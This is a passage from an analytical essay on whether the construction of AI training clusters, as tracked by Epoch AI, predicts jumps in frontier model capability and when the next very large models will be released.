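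GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 show the same pattern. GPT-5 came out only five months after GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute, yet it scored 12.4 points higher. The mismatch between compute and score is even larger when comparing models from different companies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 7.6 times as much as GPT-5, yet it scored three points lower. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute.

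Some of these comparisons make the smaller model look better than it should, and the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, so its developer could learn from what others had published. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. But only a very large correction would turn a factor of 86 into evidence that scale improves capability.

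### The case for scale

GPT-4 is the clearest jump in the data. It scored 126.2 on the index in March 2023, 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI was offering three months later. It held the record for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the longest run at the top. Rivals knew that a model of this quality was possible but needed time to gather the chips and train their own.

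Methods spread faster than chips, so companies with large clusters have a lasting advantage. Epoch AI points out that even a company that could copy a rival's methods immediately would have to start a new training run lasting perhaps three months, while the rival moved further ahead. The group doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Scale may also make training methods such as reinforcement learning more effective. A model learns little from reinforcement learning on a task it never solves. A larger base model will occasionally solve harder tasks and can learn from those successes. *Prescriptive Scaling* supports this indirectly, since it finds that the level attainable after later training rises with compute. On this view, DeepSeek's result shows what reinforcement learning adds to a given base, and a larger base would have reached a higher score with the same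 training.

Developers may also be running out of gains they can make without a new cluster. They could multiply their reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 because they had been doing so little of it. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, further growth needs more chips. The weak link between clusters and records over the past two years would then be a poor basis for predicting the next two.

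New clusters also help developers find better methods. If about 90% of OpenAI's research spending went to work other than final runs, much of the benefit of a new site probably comes from faster experiments. That benefit would appear gradually across several models, some of which OpenAI might train elsewhere. Comparing records with the first model trained on each cluster would therefore miss it. Such gradual gains also couldn't produce the jump at a specific date that the strong form of the claim predicts.

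### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

Grok 3 is evidence that scale improves capability. xAI had far more chips for it than for Grok 2, and the score rose by 8.3 points, which brought xAI much closer to the frontier. But Grok 3 still scored below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Reasoning narrowed the gap further, as Grok-3 mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored two points higher than Grok 3.

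GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its pretraining compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow measured how benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute across eight Llama 3 models and extended the relation to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the predicted line. On the ECI, it was two points above the trend for models without reasoning, and only GPT-4 was further above it. These gaps are weak evidence for the benefits of scale, because any series that starts slowly and speeds up will have its first and last points above a straight trend line.

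GPT-4.5 performed as well as its size predicted, but on the ECI it still scored five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 scores about three points higher than that Claude model on the ECI, so a general index can fail to reflect the ability that customers care about.

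The run would also have been hard to predict from cluster construction because it used several clusters. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that none of the company's clusters had enough compute on its own, in remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

Llama 4 is an example of scale failing without the right methods. Despite Meta's large cluster, Maverick only matched the score that DeepSeek-V3 had reached three months earlier. Maverick was not Meta's largest run, so its score is weak evidence of what the whole cluster could do. The unreleased Behemoth should have been a better test. It used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly beat rival models on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

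### How large a jump to expect

Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a rough estimate of what extra compute is worth when the methods stay the same. Meta released three sizes on one day in July 2024. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 115.4, the one with 70 billion 125.5 and the one with 405 billion 129.0. If all three learned from about the same amount of text, compute grew in proportion to the parameters, and the gain for each tenfold increase is

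(129.0 − 115.4) ÷ log₁₀(405 ÷ 8) ≈ 8 points

The gap between the two larger models is only about 4.6 points. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points from reasoning training, which is in the same range and agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning replaces about a tenfold increase in pretraining.

Applied to the frontier, 4.6 to 8 points per tenfold increase gives:

| Change in training compute | Expected gain | Equivalent time at 14 points a year |
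|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 to 2.4 points | 5 to 9 weeks |
| 5 times | 3.2 to 5.6 points | 3 to 5 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 to 8 points | 4 to 7 months |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which alone would account for 3 to 6 points of annual progress. Algorithmic improvements, estimated at threefold a year, would add another 2 to 4 points. Together, these are enough to explain the earlier pace of 6 points a year, but not the 14 points a year since September 2024.

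These numbers are rough because they come from three models in one family, none of which had reasoning training, and reinforcement learning may widen the gap between large and small base models. But they may explain why jumps are hard to find in the record. A model has to beat the trend by about 5.5 points to leave the 90% prediction interval, and the trend already includes the usual growth in compute. A cluster twice as large as expected would add less than half of that, and one ten times as large might still not add enough.

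Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then and scored within a point of the trend. One would expect this if developers now need ever larger clusters just to keep up the current pace of progress.

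## How far ahead construction lets forecasters see

Forecasters may be able to predict when the next very large model will arrive, even if they can't predict how good it will be. At most of the measured clusters, the lag between the cluster coming online and the model's release gives about a year of notice. Construction adds to that notice, and at the largest new sites it takes longer than the release lag.

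### What construction adds to the lag

The warning time for each measured cluster is its visible construction period plus its release lag. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, according to Epoch AI. If that period ended with Musk's announcement on 2 September 2024, work began 100 days before the first chips ran. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* gives 26 months for the whole Abilene project. Counting back from November 2026, work there began around September 2024. The start dates for the other two clusters are the dates of visible land clearing.

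| Cluster and model | Construction to first operation | Release lag | Warning time | Construction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Grok 3 | 100 days | 190 days | 290 days | 34% |
| Colossus 2, Grok 5 | 233 days | more than 414 days | more than 647 days | less than 36% |
| Abilene, GPT-6 Astra | about 390 days | 342 days | about 2 years | about 53% |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder | 1,279 days | 363 days | 4.5 years | 78% |

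Construction accounted for most of the advance warning at Abilene and Prometheus, but only about a third at the two sites where Musk's company moved into existing buildings. The Prometheus figure overstates how much warning forecasters could have had. Meta began clearing the Ohio site in April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and nobody could have guessed then that a frontier model would be trained there.

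For a model that needs a whole gigawatt, construction makes up more of forecasters' warning time. Epoch AI found that sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach that level. The measured models came out a median of about 260 days, or 0.7 years, after their cluster's second phase opened. If a model that needs the full gigawatt also came out 0.7 years after its site reached that level, forecasters would have 1.7 to 4.3 years of warning from the start of construction, with construction making up 58% to 84% of that time.

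Larger projects take longer because they run into slower constraints. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that a developer spending up to $1 billion can buy chips in about half a year. A $3 billion project needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large data center, perhaps with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. A project of about $300 billion would have to wait four to five years for new chip factories. Epoch AI based its best guess on these estimates, that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year, although in the same essay it also uses eight months as its central figure and calls four months plausible.

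The record of individual sites suggests that a year may be too little:

| Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Months from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 15.5 |
| Goodnight, Texas | 2.0 million | 28 (projected) |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 2.25 million | 34 (projected) |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 2.8 million | 48 (projected) |

Between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, capacity grew elevenfold and building time grew by 11.5 months, which closely matches Epoch AI's estimate of a year for each tenfold increase in capacity. But both sites had the same unusually fast builder. From Colossus 1 to Cedar Rapids, building time grew by about 22 months for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI's estimate also covers a company's total computing capacity, which can grow through many medium-sized sites at once, so the estimate should be lower than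 the figure for single sites.

Forecasters can learn of a site long before they learn whose model it will train. The developer QTS began clearing land at Cedar Rapids in January 2025. Epoch AI first named Meta as the likely owner and user of the chips on 30 October 2026, more than 21 months later, according to its *AI data centers updates*, and still labels this as speculative.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

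Several people have used clusters to forecast AI progress. Their forecasts could be wrong about which sites would be built, when they would open, how large the training runs would be, or how capable the models would become. None of the forecasts in the table included a capability score that can now be checked.

| Forecast | Sites | Dates | Size of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, December 2024, on systems of 100,000 H100s | Two of three had reached that size | Right | Right for the first models, but runs of this size did not become standard |
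| Nesov, December 2024, on 1 GW systems | About right | 3 to 10 months late | Largest known run probably a fifth of the forecast |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, for 2026 | Right | Right | No forecast |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024, for 2028 | About half the forecast, on current projections | Not yet due | No forecast |
| Epoch AI, November 2025, on 1 GW sites | Right about the largest, wrong about Fayetteville | Median 4 months late | No forecast |

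In December 2024 Nesov counted three training systems with about 100,000 H100s each: Colossus 1, Meta's cluster for Llama 4, and Microsoft's site at Goodyear. He expected models trained on them to appear soon and be widespread in 2025, with training runs of 2 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Goodyear had only 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025, but Nesov's timing was good. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and Llama 4 in April. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which puts it at the bottom of his range.

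He missed the change of method behind GPT-5. The clusters existed, but OpenAI had less reason to use them for one enormous pretraining run.

Nesov also expected companies to build 1 GW systems in 2025 and to release models of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from them in 2026. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene passed a gigawatt only between March and November 2026. Even a company that devoted all of Colossus 2 to one run from 15 June would have needed

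5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (1.11 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.13 × 10⁷ seconds, or 130 days

Pretraining would have ended in late October, and a large new model usually needs another four to seven months before release, so the construction delay was enough to push such a model into 2027. No company is known to have come close to that size. GPT-6 Astra's run used about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10²⁷ FLOP over four months at 40% utilization.

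Nesov's forecast was too high on compute, but a forecaster who converted it into capability would have guessed far too low. Nesov forecast models with 250 times GPT-4's compute. At 4.6 to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute, those models would have scored 11 to 19 points above GPT-4. Astra scored 40 points above GPT-4 with perhaps a fifth of the compute Nesov forecast.

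Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a longer timeline in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. He assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times:

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions of dollars |
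| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | more than $1 trillion |

The first two rows have held up well. Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips in September 2024. In June 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, with a capital cost of $35.8 billion. His growth rate was also nearly right, since Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year. When the group added random errors to its data to test the estimate, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

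Aschenbrenner was less reliable on individual sites. He repeated a rumour that a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents was under construction in Kuwait, but Epoch AI's table lists no such site. His success is therefore better evidence for extrapolating trends than for tracking construction.

The two methods disagree about 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that the site will have 4.5 million H100-equivalents and 2.3 GW of IT power in May 2028, compared with Aschenbrenner's 10 million and 10 GW. Several linked campuses could still reach his computing figure. In December 2024 Nesov expected the next step to be 5 GW by 2028, but by late 2025 he thought 2 GW more likely.

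### Whether the June 2026 forecast still holds

Epoch AI predicted that no other site would overtake Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and so far none has. Abilene has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and New Carlisle has 818,000. Epoch AI expects Fairwater in Wisconsin to have 889,000 in February 2027.

But Colossus 2 itself has grown by a third since June, from 1.11 million to 1.475 million. That already rules out reading the forecast to mean that the record would stay near 1.1 million until late 2027.

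The sites that were due to overtake it have meanwhile become smaller or later:

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest projection |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | First building in June 2026, 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 | First building in December 2026, final date unchanged |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 in November 2026, 3.5 million in November 2027 | 510,000 in December 2026, 2.25 million in November 2027 |
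| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million in December 2028, 5.2 million in December 2029 |

The date for Goodnight's first building slipped by six months, which suggests that the date for all six buildings will slip too, although it has not changed so far. That later date is based partly on regulatory filings and partly on the pace of construction at Abilene, where the buildings are similar.

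Epoch AI lowered its projection for Cedar Rapids because it now expects Nvidia's B300 chips in part of the site instead of the newer Rubin chips throughout. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* implies about 1.1 H100-equivalents per kilowatt in the first phase and 2.5 in the second. If the owner filled the whole site with B300s, it would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has now. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for Goodnight. Satellite images can show how much power and cooling a site will have, but the choice of chips can change its computing capacity by a factor of two.

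The latest projections also no longer support Epoch AI's expectation of a return to trend by late 2027 or early 2028. The trend reaches about 4.5 million in November 2027, when Cedar Rapids is projected to have half that, and about 8 million in May 2028, when Fairwater is projected to have 4.5 million.

### Dating the first model from the next size of site

Suppose that the next size of site means 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Colossus 2 had in June. The first model trained on most of such a site should come out at

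release date = projected date of full capacity + construction delay + lag from full capacity

The calculation needs a value or a distribution for each term:

- **Projected date:** 1 November 2027, between the dates for Goodnight and Cedar Rapids.
- **Construction delay:** 2, 3, 4, 10 or 14 months, each equally likely. Four of these are the delays in Epoch AI's 2025 forecasts of a gigawatt, taking the middle of the range for Colossus 2. The ten months stand for Fayetteville, which never got there. If the same happened again, the forecaster would have to wait for Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is due about six months later and might slip by the usual four.
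- **Lag:** 6, 8, 9 or 10 months, each equally likely. These are the rounded lags of Grok 3, Astra, Muse Wonder and Grok 5 from the second phase of their clusters, using Musk's latest estimate for Grok 5. The second phase is the best available stand-in for the date when a site has enough chips for the run.

If the delay and the lag are independent, there are 20 equally likely results:

| Construction delay | 6-month lag | 8-month lag | 9-month lag | 10-month lag |
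|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | July 2028 | September 2028 | October 2028 | November 2028 |
| 3 months | August 2028 | October 2028 | November 2028 | December 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2028 | November 2028 | December 2028 | January 2029 |
| 10 months | March 2029 | May 2029 | June 2029 | July 2029 |
| 14 months | July 2029 | September 2029 | October 2029 | November 2029 |

The median is December 2028. Without the two earliest and two latest results, the range is September 2028 to September 2029. A forecaster working in December 2026 therefore has about two years of notice, and one who noticed the land clearing in early 2025 had almost four.

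The construction delay accounts for about 91% of the variance and the lag for 9%. The lag's share is probably higher, because four cases are too few to show how long the lag can get, and a developer could abandon its model, as Meta abandoned Behemoth. When the lag is measured from first operation, which makes it longer, construction still accounts for two-thirds of the variance.

Other assumptions can move the whole range. The table changes them one at a time:

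| Assumption | Median release date |
|---|---|
| As above | December 2028 |
| Colossus 2 reaches 2 million first | March 2028 |
| No construction delay | July 2028 |
| Lags as long as those from first operation | March 2029 |
| Goodnight and Cedar Rapids get B300s, so Fairwater is first | June 2029 |

The second row is a real possibility. Epoch AI projected in August that a third building would add 712,000 H100-equivalents to Colossus 2 in February 2027. If the capacity that has appeared since August is in a different building, the total would reach about 2.2 million on that date. SpaceX would then have to use most of the site for one model, which seems unlikely while it rents so much of its capacity to other companies.

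The median can move by 15 months depending on which site comes first and which chips it uses, which is slightly more than the width of the range in the main calculation. Knowing what the owners have ordered from Nvidia would help much more than better data on release lags.

The forecast gives a date and implies little about a jump in scores. A site with 2 million H100-equivalents has eight times the capacity Astra's run used. By the rough conversion from compute to score, a run of the same length there would add 4 to 7 points. If progress continues at 14 points a year, the record will rise by about 31 points between Astra's release and December 2028, with the larger run as one of several contributors.

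### The case for the strong claim

The best argument for the strong claim is that the slowest parts of construction, most clearly power, are now visible and hard to speed up. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* describes three buildings as complete in September 2026, with others well advanced. But Epoch AI expects none of them to run until the end of 2028, when the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, plans to have two gas power plants ready beside the campus. The utility's schedule therefore gives forecasters more than two years of notice.

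Putting up a data center building faster helps little if its power supply isn't ready. Epoch AI reported that 12 of Meta's weatherproof tents in the northern part of its Prometheus site looked complete in August 2026. Six of them are waiting for a power plant and may not open until July 2028.

By late 2028 the forecast also depends less on any single site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, from April 2026, lists five further American sites for OpenAI, each with a planned capacity of 2.5 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and due in the last quarter of 2028. OpenAI could cancel one, as it did with the expansion at Abilene, and several could open a year late. At least one is still likely to reach 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029.

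The pause in record sites offers a fair test of the strong claim. Until mid-2026, the record doubled about every seven months. The next doubling, from 1.1 million, should take until late 2027 even if nothing slips, and until about March 2028 with a typical delay. If the strong claim is right and models follow about eight and a half months after a site, progress should slow from roughly March 2027 to December 2028, then jump. The growth of Colossus 2 makes this prediction less sharp, but it still holds. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year throughout, the size of the largest site has little to do with the pace of progress.

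### The case against it

The measured clusters give the claim little support so far, because they have given forecasters long notice of large models but not of a jump in scores. Three of the four gave more than a year of warning. Of those three, only Abilene has produced a record model, Astra, and its score was within a point of the trend. Colossus 1 gave less than ten months of warning, and the model trained on it, Grok 3, did not set a record.

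Construction gave forecasters no advance notice of the speed-up that began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, the change that mattered most. Tracking every construction site in America in the summer of 2024 would not have revealed it.

Developers can use a new site long before it is finished, as OpenAI did at Abilene for GPT-5.5. A forecaster who counted from the full site's completion would have expected it to affect model releases much later than it did.

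Fast construction reduces forecasters' warning time less at the largest sites, which take longer to build. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, but the full cluster needed only about 150 MW. It took 13 to 16 months to bring Colossus 2 past a gigawatt, even with an existing building and its own gas turbines. Epoch AI suggests that a government programme with enormous spending, or construction robots, could shorten building times further. Even then, forecasters would probably see several months of work at a gigawatt site before the release lag began.

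Secrecy is harder to judge because a well-hidden site would not be in the data. Forecasters found some of the known sites by luck or through other people's work. Epoch AI learned of Goodnight from the data company Aterio and of Amazon's Mississippi sites from the *New York Times*. It searches most thoroughly in the United States and says it may have missed a large facility elsewhere.

Outsiders can misjudge how much power a site is using even when the company hasn't hidden it. Abilene is among the most closely watched sites in the world, but in April 2026 Epoch AI had to halve its estimate of the power running there, from 0.6 to 0.3 GW, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of computing equipment was in use.

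### What an absence of construction rules out

Construction is more useful for showing what can't happen by a given date. The calculation starts with the largest site and an ordinary run, which lasts four months at 40% utilization and uses 16-bit arithmetic. A forecaster who wants to rule something out should then be generous to the developer. The site could be 1.5 times as large as estimated, the run could last nine months, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed of each chip:

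1.5 × (9 ÷ 4) × 2 = 6.75

| Date of capacity | Largest projected site | Ordinary run | Generous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Colossus 2, 1.475 million | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, 2.25 million | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin, 4.5 million | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

On these figures, no developer could start a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP at a single site before about 2028. Such a run would be 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It would take most of a year and be followed by post-training, so a release before 2029 is very unlikely.

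The same reasoning gives a minimum delay for sites that nobody has started building. The fastest gigawatt site took a little over a year to build, and the shortest lag between a second phase coming online and a model's release was five and a half months. If there is no sign of another site of that size in December 2026, a model that needs one should not appear before about the middle of 2028.

The limit for a whole company is much looser than the limit for a single campus. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so a developer that managed to link several campuses could exceed the limit for any one campus. To rule that out, a forecaster would have to add up all the sites the developer could use and judge how well it could connect them.

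An owner can also replace the chips in a finished building. At the two densities projected for Cedar Rapids, Rubin chips provide about 2.2 times as much computing per kilowatt as B300s. If SpaceX refilled Colossus 2 with Rubin chips, and the power and cooling equipment could support the new racks, the site would go from 1.475 million to more than 3 million H100-equivalents. It would then have more computing capacity than Cedar Rapids, but satellite images of the upgrade might show only delivery trucks.
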